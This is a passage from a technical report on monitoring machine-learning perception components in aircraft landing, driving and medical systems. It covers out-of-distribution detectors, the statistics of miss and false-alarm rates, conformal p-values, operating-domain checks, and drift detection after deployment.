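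### Corrupted runway images

In a second experiment, the researchers corrupted the same images in five ways, at three strengths each. The recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the corruption, and the researchers tested only the other two monitors. The table gives some of the results, with rejection rates calculated from the published figures.

| Corruption | Images the model misread | OOD monitor: images rejected | OOD monitor: undetected errors | Out-of-model-scope monitor: images rejected | Out-of-model-scope monitor: undetected errors |
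|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | 31.9% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 15.3% | 28.0% |
| Large noise | 81.6% | 100% | 0.0% | 13.2% | 76.9% |
| Small fog | 24.2% | 40.0% | 15.3% | 12.6% | 19.2% |
| Large fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 17.0% | 21.3% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 32.7% | 17.0% | 32.6% |
| Large brightness change | 60.5% | 100% | 0.0% | 30.2% | 40.1% |

On noisy images, the OOD monitor caught nearly every error because it rejected nearly every image. With large noise this was clearly right, because the model misread four images in five. With small noise it meant discarding the 68% of images the model had read correctly. Dario and colleagues defend this as a precaution and argue that such corruptions are rare in practice. That is reasonable for a sudden fault, but a camera that became slightly noisier with age could trigger the monitor on every approach.

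The out-of-model-scope monitor caught few errors. Under large noise it did worse than chance, since the model was wrong on only 36% of the images the monitor rejected, compared with 82% of all images. The researchers suggest that noise disturbs both the model and the monitor that depends on it. Missing boxes may also contribute, because this monitor checks only the boxes that the model draws.

The OOD monitor also did badly when a corruption barely changed the four properties it measures. Under medium frosted blur, it rejected about as many images as in the first experiment and let through most of the model's errors.

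Both monitors were simple and the model was very small, so better versions could change these results considerably. The researchers conclude that the monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

### Predicting when a model will miss a person

A team that wants to catch a model's errors can train a monitor on them directly. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) did this in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* for YOLOv8, a model that draws boxes around objects. They labelled an image unsafe if YOLOv8 missed at least one person in it and safe otherwise.

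Their monitor also uses DINO, a foundation model for images. The monitor converts YOLOv8's internal features and DINO's features into two lists of 64 numbers each and measures the angle between them. Training makes the angle small for safe images and large for unsafe ones, so a large angle is a sign that YOLOv8 has missed someone.

YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in 2,693 everyday photographs. When the researchers set the monitor to reject 5% of safe images, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted. Part of this gain may come from rejecting crowded photographs, where YOLOv8 has more chances to miss someone.

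Three OOD detectors, which used only YOLOv8's features, raised the figure to at most 65.5%. Their AUROC for separating safe from unsafe images was 52% to 54%, compared with 92.9% for the new monitor. This strongly supports Guérin and colleagues' argument, because all the photographs were ordinary and the detectors barely separated those YOLOv8 had misread from the rest.

On unfamiliar images, the new monitor's lead over the nearest-neighbour detector shrank from 39 points of AUROC to 11. Across six collections, including cartoons, sketches and bad weather, the monitor's average AUROC fell to 80.3%, while the nearest-neighbour detector's rose from 54.3% to 68.9%. The model found an average of only 34.2% of the people in images the new monitor accepted, compared with 29.1% without a monitor and 32.8% with the nearest-neighbour detector. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85% for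 both normal images and new visual domains, which its own results contradict.

The weather images are the closest to a landing camera's conditions. On these images, the monitor raised the share of people YOLOv8 found from 66.1% to 71.4%, so YOLOv8 still missed more than a quarter of the people in the images the monitor accepted.

### Reasons to detect unusual inputs anyway

OOD detectors have the practical advantage of not needing examples of the model's errors. Zimmermann and colleagues had over 64,000 labelled photographs for training and for setting the threshold. A runway team also has labelled images, but only of conditions it thought to collect. If it has no images of runways on salt flats, it can't train a monitor on the model's errors there or count how many of those errors a monitor catches. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) similarly distinguishes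 known faults, which designers can build checks for, from unforeseen events, for which they have to rely on OOD detection.

Guérin and colleagues' argument is largely compatible with this. They object to how researchers evaluate OOD detectors, but say most of the methods can be used to catch errors without modification. They also recommend including unusual images when testing whether a monitor catches errors.

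OOD detectors can also be independent of the model they monitor. In the runway study, noise disrupted both the model and the monitor of its logits, but the monitor that measured the image directly still responded. Guerin and colleagues changed the lighting in CIFAR-10 photographs and found a smaller difference between a monitor that used the classifier's own features and one that used a separately trained autoencoder. The first had a safety gain of 7.4% and an availability cost of 15.4%, which is no better than rejecting the same number of images at random. The autoencoder had a safety gain of 18.4% and an availability cost of 30.4%, which is slightly better than random.

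Another argument is that a correct answer on an unfamiliar input may be luck. Suppose a model has learned to look for a runway near the centre of the image. It will be right on most well-aligned approaches, even at an unfamiliar airport, and wrong when a road is there instead. Judging the monitor by whether it catches the model's errors treats the lucky answers as ones it should have accepted.

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, tried to check whether a runway model bases its answer on relevant features of the image. They broke the model's internal features into 512 recurring patterns. Patterns that behaved the same way across four sources of runway images counted as content, such as runway edges, and the rest counted as style, such as haze. Their monitor rejects an image if the model has found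 too few of the features it needs for the task. It used 34 of the patterns, 78% of them content, and had an AUROC of 96% on an artificial test set.

They call this out-of-model-scope detection too, although under their definition an image can be out of scope even if the model's answer is correct. The approach is promising, but its test for content isn't conclusive. If the runway were near the centre of the image in all four sources, a pattern that responded to the centre might also count as content.

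The runway results under large fog show why being right most of the time may not be enough. The model was correct on about 71% of those images, so rejecting them all would make the system unavailable in many cases where it would have been right. But a 29% error rate is too high for landing an aircraft, so the correct answers are useful only if a monitor can separate them from the wrong ones. The out-of-model-scope monitor could not do this, as the model was still wrong on about 26% of the images the monitor accepted.

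Some dangerous images don't involve a model error. If the model draws a perfect box around a closed runway with a painted cross, its answer is correct by the runway study's standard. Rejecting the image would add to the monitor's availability cost, even though it could prevent a fatal landing. Developers could relabel closed runways so that a box around one counts as an error, but only if they had anticipated this case.

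Some systems combine the two kinds of monitor. The robot in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) first checks whether a predicted situation resembles its training examples, and predicts failures only if it does. The evidence supports this division. A team can count errors directly in conditions for which it has labelled images, and the simple OOD monitor in the runway study added almost nothing in those conditions. Without labelled images, the team has no error rate to rely on, so an unfamiliar input is a good enough reason to reject the model's answer.

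## Can detection be written as a requirement that a test can show to be met?

None of the published rules sets a miss rate or a false alarm rate, so developers have to choose their own. Hodge and colleagues advise them to do so when they specify the system, by stating the maximum false positive rate allowed at a given true positive rate. A requirement for "a robust OOD detector" doesn't set a measurable target.

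For the runway system, a first attempt might read: "The detector shall flag at least 95% of unusual images and at most 5% of normal ones." A test could check this, and the target would be ambitious on the harder benchmarks. But Hodge and colleagues warn against treating a high score as proof of safety, because a system that works correctly 99% of the time can still cause serious hazards in the other 1%. The required rates have to be based on how often the system can tolerate each kind of error.

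### How many false alarms can the system afford?

A camera that records 10 images a second produces 36,000 an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of them raises 1,800 false alarms an hour. An approach from 3 nautical miles out at 70 metres a second takes about 80 seconds. In that time the camera would record about 800 images, and the detector would wrongly flag about 40 of them.

Suppose the operator accepts one false alarm per 100 hours of video, or about one per 4,500 approaches. A hundred hours contain 3.6 million images, so the false alarm rate per image has to be about 3 in 10 million, which is 180,000 times lower than 5%.

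The rarity of unusual images makes the problem worse. If one image in 100,000 is unusual, and the detector has a miss rate and a false alarm rate of 5% each, then 100,000 images produce on average:

- 0.95 correct alarms, from the one unusual image
- about 5,000 false alarms, from the 99,999 normal ones

Only about 0.02% of the alarms are correct. A pilot who checked every alarm would look up more than 5,000 times for each real problem, and would soon stop looking. Reducing the miss rate to zero would hardly change the 0.02%. To make half of the alarms correct, the team would have to reduce the false alarm rate to about 1 in 100,000.

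Counting approaches is more realistic than counting images, because unusual images usually come in long runs. If one approach in 1,000 is unusual, and the system detects 95% of those and raises a false alarm on one normal approach in 1,000, about half of its alarms are correct. The requirement should therefore specify whether its rates apply to images, approaches or hours.

### Why combining images helps less than it seems

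A system can wait for several flagged images in a row before it raises an alarm. If false alarms were independent, the probability of five in a row would be 0.05^5, or about 3 in 10 million. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate would then meet the operator's target almost exactly, with a delay of only half a second.

In real video, though, false alarms persist from one image to the next. Suppose the detector's overall false alarm rate is still 5%, but when it wrongly flags one image, it has a 90% chance of wrongly flagging the next. False alarms then come in runs that last ten images on average. There are about 180 runs an hour, and 66% of them last at least five images, so the system raises 118 false alarms an hour instead of one every 94 hours.

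To get back to one per 100 hours, it would have to wait for about 94 flagged images in a row. That takes more than nine seconds, during which the aircraft covers about 660 metres. This figure assumes that every run ends by chance, but a false alarm caused by the scenery may last for the whole approach.

Correlated misses limit the benefit in the same way. A detector that misses half of all foggy images at random will flag the fog within a few images, but one whose features don't represent a painted cross will miss the cross in all 800 images.

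### How many examples does it take to show a low miss rate?

The acceptable miss rate depends on the rest of the system. Suppose one approach in 1,000 contains something unusual, the model misreads half of these, and the pilots overlook one in ten of the resulting errors. The team wants fewer than one accident from this cause in 10 million approaches. With a miss rate of m, it needs

1/1,000 × m × 1/2 × 1/10 ≤ 1/10,000,000

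which gives a miss rate of at most 0.2%. Without pilots to catch errors, the limit would be 0.02%. These inputs are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the failures are independent. Fog that confuses the camera may well confuse the pilots too.

To show with 95% confidence that a detector's miss rate is below m, the team can test it on n unusual examples and require that it miss none. If the true miss rate were m or higher, the chance of it missing none would be at most (1 − m)^n, so n must be large enough to make (1 − m)^n no more than 5%.

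| Miss rate to rule out | Examples needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 |
| 0.02% | 14,978 |

If the detector misses one example, ruling out a miss rate of 1% takes 473 examples instead of 299. To pass reliably, a detector also has to be much better than the requirement. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5% would get through 299 examples without a miss only 22% of the time.

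The examples must be independent, so the team needs 300 separate foggy approaches, preferably at many airports, and not 300 images from one.

They must also represent the unusual inputs that the system will meet in use, and this condition is much harder to satisfy. Let u be the share of those inputs that belong to kinds absent from the test. The overall miss rate is then

(1 − u) × m_known + u × m_new

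where m_known is the miss rate on the kinds in the test and m_new is the rate on the others. Suppose a team tests fog and snow and finds no misses, but 10% of the unusual inputs in service are of other kinds, and the detector misses 80% of those. The overall miss rate is at least 8%. Testing 300,000 foggy and snowy approaches instead of 300 would pin down m_known very precisely, but it would reveal nothing about u or m_new.

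A random sample from real operation would avoid this problem, because it would contain unforeseen kinds of input in proportion to how often they occur. If one approach in 1,000 is unusual, however, collecting 300 examples would take about 300,000 approaches. People would have to find the examples, because the detector's alarms would not include the ones it missed. The sample would also provide little information about conditions that arise later, and the team needs the evidence before the system enters service.

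### What conformal p-values guarantee

A false alarm rate is easier to establish, because normal images are plentiful. Conformal p-values are a way to set the threshold with a mathematical guarantee, even when the team has few images. The procedure works with any detector:

1. Set aside n normal images that played no part in training. These are the calibration images.
2. Score the calibration images and the new image with the detector.
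3. Count how many calibration images score at least as high as the new one, and call this number k.
4. Calculate p = (k + 1)/(n + 1).
5. Flag the new image if p is no higher than the chosen false alarm rate.

With 19 calibration images and a chosen rate of 5%, three new images might give these results:

| New image | Calibration images with at least as high a score | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
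| Clear approach | 8 | 9/20 = 45% | Passes |
| Light haze | 2 | 3/20 = 15% | Passes |
| Dense fog | 0 | 1/20 = 5% | Flagged |

The guarantee holds because, if the new image is normal and comes from the same source as the other 19, each of the 20 images is equally likely to have the highest score. The new one therefore ranks first, and triggers a false alarm, at most one time in 20. This relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the images is equally likely. According to *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021), the method works with any machine-learning model, and its guarantee holds for finite samples without assumptions about the shape of the distribution. The method does need calibration data that contain no unusual images.

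The smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a low false alarm rate requires a large calibration set. A rate of 3 in 10 million would require about 3.6 million images. Images from the same approach are also more alike than images from different approaches, which breaks the symmetry. A runway team could avoid both problems by giving each approach a single score, that of its most unusual image. Then 999 calibration approaches would be enough for a limit of one false alarm per 1,000 approaches.

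The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets a team might have collected. With only 19 images, there is a 13.5% chance (0.9^19) that none falls in the top tenth of normal scores. About one team in seven would therefore have an actual false alarm rate above 10%, despite having chosen 5%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* offers adjusted p-values that are valid, with high probability, for the calibration set a team actually has. In its simulations, the adjusted p-values detected fewer outliers on average.

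Exchangeability is an assumption about future data, and it is easy to violate. A team that calibrates on summer approaches has no guarantee in winter or after the camera lens has aged.

The guarantee does not limit how many unusual images the detector misses. Suppose the detector ignores the image and returns a random number as its score. The new score still has one chance in 20 of ranking first among 20, so the guarantee holds. But the detector also flags only 5% of unusual images and misses the rest. A valid conformal p-value therefore shows that false alarms are under control, but not that the detector is useful.

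### Checking the operating conditions with other sensors

A team can reduce what the detector has to catch by narrowing the ODD and checking its limits with instruments that don't depend on the model. If the runway system only operates when an airport reports good visibility, the image detector no longer has to catch most fog. In the accident calculation above, reducing unusual approaches from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 raises the acceptable miss rate from 0.2% to 2%, so the test needs 149 examples instead of 1,497.

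Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tested this approach in flight. They used a drone and mannequins to represent an air taxi checking its landing pad for people with a camera. The ODD allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres a second and camera angles within 10° of vertical, inside a fixed area. The monitor took speed, position and attitude from the drone's navigation sensors and calculated the height above ground using a terrain map.

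The researchers made twelve flights and broke at least one of these limits in six of them. They recorded 6,993 images and labelled 587 of them, chosen at random, which contained 684 mannequins.

| Images | Precision (share of the model's boxes that were correct) | Recall (share of mannequins found) |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled images | 74% | 51% |
| Only those inside the ODD | 96% | 87% |

Simple checks on height, speed and angle thus removed most of the model's errors, without any test of whether an image looked unusual. The gain would be smaller in routine service, where aircraft would rarely fly at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45°. The model also still missed 13% of the mannequins under the conditions it was designed for. Torens and colleagues suggest that an aircraft could hover for a few seconds and look several times. This would help if the misses were independent, but a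 mannequin missed in one image is probably hard to see in the next.

They also covered the lens with three layers of transparent tape to imitate a fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy barely changed, but the amount of edges never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 on the flights inside the ODD. A threshold between those values would have caught every blurred image without flagging any image from those flights. However, all the blurred images came from one flight with one kind of blur, so they count as roughly one independent example when estimating the miss rate.

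Instruments can't detect every unusual condition. A height sensor won't detect a painted cross that marks a runway as closed, but an up-to-date list of closed runways would show the closure. A team can ask, for each unusual condition it can foresee, whether some source other than the camera image would reveal it. The image detector then has to handle only the conditions that those sources don't cover.

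### Making false alarms cheap

The tolerable false alarm rate depends on what happens after an alarm. If the runway system abandons the landing, one false alarm in 1,000 approaches may be too many. If it instead uses satellite navigation for the next second, 40 false alarms per approach might be acceptable, and a detector with a 5% false alarm rate could be good enough.

Torens and colleagues write that an air taxi that wrongly detects a person on the pad can hover and check again, fly to another landing site or hand over to a pilot. An aeroplane can't hover, so a detector that is adequate for an air taxi might not be adequate for an aeroplane. False detections at several sites at once could still leave an air taxi with nowhere to land.

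Returning to normal operation also needs a rule. If a system switches back as soon as an image looks normal, it may flip repeatedly between the model and the fallback. If it never switches back, one false alarm disables the model for the rest of the flight. The monitor in the flight tests showed its warnings to an operator on the ground and was not connected to the autopilot, so the flights tested the checks but not an automatic response.

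### A published safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for a machine-learning component that includes an OOD detector. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. Its ODD is deliberately tiny: a country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line. Even so, the safety case needed 34 documents and other pieces of evidence.

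SMIRK decides whether to brake in five steps:

1. Radar detects an object and estimates the time to collision.
2. If this is under four seconds, a YOLOv5 model looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether the image resembles the training data.
4. A set of rules checks that the result is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian isn't flying.
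5. If everything agrees, the car brakes.

The radar reduces the number of images the detector has to check. If objects were on a collision course for ten seconds in every hour, the detector would process at most 100 images an hour instead of 36,000, and a 5% false alarm rate would produce 5 false alarms instead of 1,800.

The requirements give numbers, as Hodge and colleagues recommend. Engineers who had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 images that the developers had not used. In the results below, a false positive is a box that doesn't match a pedestrian closely enough.

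| Requirement | Limit | Model alone | Model with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the autoencoder, the model exceeded the limit on false positives. With it, the component easily met that limit but missed about 18 times as many nearby pedestrians. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component with the autoencoder met every requirement. For sequences, it met the 3% limit they used in the test but not the requirement itself, which is that 99% of sequences pass.

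All of the extra misses were pedestrians less than 50 metres away, and 92% were images of a male construction worker. The three people in the training data wore casual or business clothes, so the autoencoder probably rejected him because he looked unfamiliar. In that sense it worked as intended, but in SMIRK the car doesn't brake when an image is rejected.

Borg and colleagues chose this response because the driver can still brake if the system fails to, but has no chance to counteract the system braking for no reason. This reasoning depends on an attentive driver. In a driverless car, the same response could be fatal to anyone in unfamiliar clothes.

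The evidence about unusual objects is limited. The only ones used were five geometric shapes, and the independent test included two of them, a cube and a pyramid, in 20 scenarios each. The component never accepted either as a pedestrian. If the 40 scenarios count as independent examples, this result rules out an acceptance rate above about 7% with 95% confidence. If each shape counts as one example, the result rules out only rates above about 78% at the same confidence. Neither figure applies to other kinds of object, such as an animal or a rolling tyre.

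The team also tested the whole system in simulated drives. The car braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, including four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. The car never braked for a shape in the 13 scenarios that contained one. These results are better than the image tests suggest, because one timely detection is enough to start braking. But four successful runs with the construction worker are too few to rule out frequent failures.

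Some of the component's false positives would also have been harmless. After the autoencoder had removed the shapes, most of the remaining false positives were distant children with badly fitting boxes, and braking for a child is correct even when the box fits badly. Error rates are more informative when the requirement counts errors by their effect on what the car does.

### Acting on the worst plausible case

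Instead of accepting or rejecting an image, a system can ask how wrong the model might be and whether an error of that size would be dangerous. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, did this for a simulated car that follows its lane and keeps its distance from the car in front. Two models estimate the car's position in the lane, its heading and the distance ahead. The correction has three steps:

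1. Before use, train another network on 5,000 pairs of model estimates and true values. For each estimate, it learns the set of true situations that could have produced it.
2. While driving, look up this set for the current estimate.
3. Give the controller the riskiest situation in the set, meaning the one closest to a collision or to leaving the lane.

For example, the models might estimate a distance of 30 metres to the car in front. If the true distance could be anywhere from 22 to 33 metres, the controller acts as if it were 22.

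Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the car safe under certain assumptions. The controller must be safe when it has perfect information, and any action that is safe in a riskier situation must also be safe in a less risky one. The true situation must also always be inside the predicted set, a condition they call conformance.

The tests covered 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect information, all 54 runs were safe. With the models' estimates, 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure, and only the 9 in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe, kept the other 9 safe, and made journeys only 2.8% longer on average. An unnecessary correction therefore does little harm, because the car drives a little more cautiously instead of stopping.

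In the 12 runs that remained unsafe, the true situation was sometimes outside the predicted set, so the theorem's assumption didn't hold. On separate test data, the set contained the true situation 91.2% of the time. The proof is sound, but it depends on an assumption that the team can check only on conditions it has collected. In weather unlike any of the 20 settings used for training, the predicted sets could be wrong more often, and the method would give no warning.

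### Which requirements can a test support?

A runway team could split its requirement into parts and provide separate evidence for each. The numbers of approaches below assume 95% confidence and no errors in the test.

| Requirement | Evidence | Can a test show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the camera's position whenever roll exceeds 10° | Ordinary tests of the software and instruments | Yes |
| Raise a false alarm on at most 1 in 1,000 normal approaches | 2,995 normal approaches | Yes, for the airports, seasons and cameras in the sample |
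| Flag at least 99% of approaches with visibility below a stated limit | 299 separate approaches in such conditions | Yes, for the types of poor visibility in the sample |
| Flag at least 99% of all unusual approaches | 299 unusual approaches sampled at random from future operation | No, because nobody can draw that sample |

Most safety engineers would probably still want something like the last row, because it covers the closed runway that nobody thought to photograph. The team can't support that requirement with a pass rate, but it can list the kinds of unusual input it tested, including some it didn't use to develop the detector, and design the system so that a missed input is less likely to cause an accident. An authority then has to judge whether that argument is good enough.

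## How does detection help to monitor a deployed model's use?

Once the runway system is in service, its developers can start collecting the sample of real operation that they lacked before approval. A detector helps them pick out individual images worth examining, and a change in how often it raises alarms can show that conditions have changed, but both uses depend on good records.

### Who records what

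EASA distinguishes three purposes for recorded data, and different people carry out each.

| Purpose | Who does it | EASA's example | What a detector's log adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring safe usage | The organisation that uses the system, such as an airline | A flight data monitoring programme | Which airports and conditions cause alarms, and what the pilots did next |
| Continuous safety assessment | The applicant, usually the developer | Checking whether inputs have drifted from the ODD's assumptions | Changes in scores over months, and images to label |
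| Accident investigation | Official safety investigators | Crash-protected flight recorders | Whether the system had treated the last images as unusual |

Under Objective EXP-08, the applicant should add the results of the three monitors (for inputs, outputs and confidence) to the list of recorded data. Under EXP-09, the applicant should also provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. Recording should start automatically, no later than when the system starts. The records should show the nature, time and severity of each deviation from expected behaviour, along with the inputs and outputs during the deviation and, as far as possible, before it.

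EASA links EXP-08 only to the records for the first two purposes. Its list of records for accident investigation includes inputs, outputs and unexpected behaviour, but not the monitors' results. Investigators would want to know whether the detector had been raising alarms before a crash, so a careful team would also store the detector's scores in the crash-protected recorder.

Storage limits how much data a team can keep. An uncompressed image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes about 3 megabytes, so the 800 images of one approach take about 2.5 gigabytes, while their detector scores take about 3 kilobytes in total. A team could keep every score, but only the images from a few seconds before and after each alarm.

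The team should also keep all the images from a small random sample of approaches, so that people can look for cases the detector missed. If one approach in 1,000 is unusual, a 1% sample of 100,000 approaches will contain only about one that is unusual. The team can improve its chances of finding misses by keeping more of the approaches that scored just below the threshold.

### From single alarms to alarm rates

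A single alarm says little about whether conditions have changed, because the detector also flags some normal inputs. The number of alarms is more informative. Suppose a detector normally flags 1% of inputs. Among 10,000 independent inputs, it flags 100 on average, with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10

A batch with 200 flags is ten standard deviations above the average, so something has almost certainly changed, even if each flagged image looks like an ordinary false alarm.

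However, images from a camera aren't independent. At ten images a second, 10,000 images cover only 12 or 13 approaches. If the detector has a 90% chance of flagging the next image after it has flagged one, the standard deviation rises from 10 to about 43. Roughly 2% of batches would then reach 200 flags by chance.

Counting approaches instead of images removes most of this problem. If the detector normally flags 1% of approaches, 10,000 approaches again produce about 100 flags. But approaches to the same airport on the same day share the same weather. For groups of m approaches with a correlation of r between any two in a group, the variance is larger by a factor of

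1 + (m − 1) × r

With 20 approaches per group and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8 and the standard deviation is about 22. A total of 200 flags is then 4.6 standard deviations above the average, which is still strong evidence of a change.

The price is time. A fleet of 50 aircraft, each making four landings a day, needs 50 days to complete 10,000 approaches.

A fleet-wide total can also hide a local problem. Suppose an airport that receives 100 of the 10,000 approaches installs new runway lights, and the detector flags 30 of its approaches instead of the usual one. The fleet's total rises only from 100 to 129, which is easier to mistake for chance than the rise from one to 30 at that airport. But a team that checks 100 airports separately needs a stricter threshold for each, because a 5% false-alarm rate at each airport would produce about five false alarms in every round.

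The comparison period also matters. If the detector flags 0.5% of approaches each July and 2% each January, comparing each month with the one before would cause an alarm every winter. Comparing each January with the previous January would avoid these alarms.

### Testing for a change in the inputs

Counting flags ignores how high the scores were. Hodge and colleagues mention sensor mountings that wear out and vibrate more, which would gradually blur a camera's images. If this raised the average score from 0.20 to 0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.10 and an alarm threshold of 0.50, few additional images would exceed the threshold. But the average over 1,000 independent approaches has a standard error of 0.003, so a rise of 0.02 would be easy to see.

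A two-sample test makes this kind of comparison between a reference sample, usually from the period when the developers validated the system, and a recent one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works on one measured value at a time, such as brightness or one of the model's internal features:

D = max_t |F_ref(t) − F_new(t)|

F_ref(t) is the share of reference values at or below t, and F_new(t) is the same share for recent values. If average brightness is at most 110 in 30% of the reference approaches and 42% of the recent ones, D is at least 12 percentage points. With 1,000 independent approaches in each sample, D would exceed 6.1 points by chance less than 5% of the time.

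For a model with 512 features, testing each feature at the 5% level would produce about 26 false alarms even if nothing had changed. The usual correction divides the 5% level by 512, which raises the gap needed to raise an alarm from 6.1 to 10 points.

Testing features separately can miss changes in how they combine. For example, haze and a low sun might each be as common as before but now occur together. Another method is to train a small classifier to tell reference approaches from recent ones, then test it on approaches it hasn't seen. If nothing has changed, it should be right about 50% of the time. On 1,000 such approaches, split evenly between reference and recent, the standard deviation of its accuracy would be 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 56% is strong evidence of a change. Engineers may also be able to see what changed by looking at the images the classifier most confidently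 labels as recent.

A classifier trained to separate old images from new ones may detect only a trivial difference, such as a new image-compression setting. Like Lee and Kang's detectors, it can learn to recognise particular image collections instead of unusual content.

#### Checking continuously

These tests are designed for a single comparison. A team that repeats one every day at the 5% level, with new data each time, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. Sequential tests avoid this problem. One simple version keeps a running number W, which measures the evidence that the flag rate has doubled from 1% to 2%:

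1. Start with W = 1.
2. After a flagged approach, multiply W by 0.02/0.01 = 2.
3. After an unflagged approach, multiply W by 0.98/0.99 ≈ 0.99.
4. Raise an alarm if W reaches 100.

If the flag rate is still 1%, the chance that W ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often the team checks it. This holds only if each approach has at most a 1% chance of a flag, whatever happened on earlier approaches. Approaches that share the same weather would violate that condition, so the team might use only one approach per airport per day.

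If the true rate is 2% from the start, W reaches 100 after about 1,200 approaches on average. At 5%, it takes about 180.

The test reacts slowly if the change comes late, because W shrinks while conditions are normal. After 5,000 ordinary approaches, W is typically around one six-millionth, and detecting a doubled flag rate then takes about 5,000 more approaches. A method called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum") prevents this extra delay by resetting W to 1 whenever it falls below 1. False alarms then become inevitable in the long run, but the team can control how often they occur. With an alarm level of 10,000, false alarms come at least 10,000 approaches apart on average, and the test detects a doubled rate after roughly 2,400 approaches, regardless of when the change begins.

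### Changes that the tests miss

All these tests use only the inputs, or values the model computes from them, so they can't detect a change in the correct answer when the inputs stay the same. A British speed-limit sign and a French one can both show "50" in a red ring, but the British sign means miles per hour and the French one kilometres per hour. In France, a sign reader built for Britain would overstate the limit by 60%, and the tests would not flag the sign as unusual. Similarly, an airport might announce that a runway is closed before anyone has painted a cross on it.

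Software faults can also appear without any change in the inputs. Waymo, a robotaxi company, reported one to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how Waymo's cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on while its lights were still flashing, because the software had calculated that the cars were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.

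In October, Waymo's engineers found the fault while investigating an increase in the rate at which its cars passed stopped school buses. Field monitoring had picked up the first known case on 22 September. The buses looked the same as before, so a test on camera images would have had nothing unusual to detect. Waymo was counting what its cars did rather than detector alarms, but the same statistics apply to both. A rate was more useful than a total because cars meet more school buses once the school year begins.

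Waymo updated the cars in November 2025 and recalled 3,067 of them. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Tests on inputs can also react to changes that don't matter. With a million independent images in each sample, a difference of 0.2 levels in average brightness would be highly statistically significant but unlikely to affect the model. Light fog barely affected the segmentation models that Schmidt and colleagues tested, so if it became more common at one airport, the alarm rate might rise with no loss of accuracy.

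To find out whether a change is harmful, the team has to compare the model's answers with correct ones. After each landing, the runway system's team can use the recorded flight path and the runway's surveyed position to calculate where the box should have been in every image. It could then plot the model's error rate next to the alarm rate. If only the alarm rate rises, the change has probably been harmless so far. For most other camera systems, people have to label a sample of the images to get the correct answers.

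### Use outside the intended domain

Monitoring can also reveal, sometimes without any image analysis, that people are using a system in places or for purposes its developers never intended. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car built for Europe that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. The sign is hard for an image detector to flag if it resembles a European one, but the car's satellite navigation would show that the car was in China long before it reached the sign. The same check would solve the problem of the British car in France.

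Medical imaging is harder, because a hospital can replace a scanner without anyone telling the developers. Suppose this happens and a detector immediately flags 90% of the new scanner's images. This shows that the images look different, but not that the diagnoses are worse. To check the diagnoses, radiologists could label 200 of the new scans. If the model used to be right 92% of the time and its accuracy hasn't changed, it should get about 184 right, with a standard deviation of 3.8. A result of 170 would be good evidence that the new scanner has reduced the model's accuracy.

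Using a model at a new hospital can also cause problems even when every scan looks ordinary. For example, a model might correctly flag 90% of patients with a disease and wrongly flag 10% of those without it. At a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, half of the patients it flags would be ill, but in a screening programme where 1% of people have the disease, only about 8% would be.

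A detector that scores each scan separately is unlikely to raise an alarm, because healthy and diseased scans both resemble the training data. But the proportion of diseased scans has changed, so the model flags 18% of patients at the clinic and only 10.8% in the screening programme. Among 1,000 patients, that is 108 positive results instead of 180, a difference of about six standard deviations, so counting the positive results would reveal the change.

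In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in actual use, including how to detect changes in their inputs and outputs. Guidance that it finalised in December 2024 covers how a manufacturer can respond to a problem it finds. The manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes in advance the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each.

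### One alarm, followed to a new ODD

An unusual image leads to a safer system only after a team has acted on the alarm. For example, the runway system might raise an alarm when an aircraft approaches an airport just after heavy rain and the wet runway mirrors the sky. The ODD has no parameter for the state of the runway surface.

1. **Logging.** The detector flags 60 images in a row. The recorder saves them with the ten seconds before, the model's boxes, and the aircraft's position and attitude.
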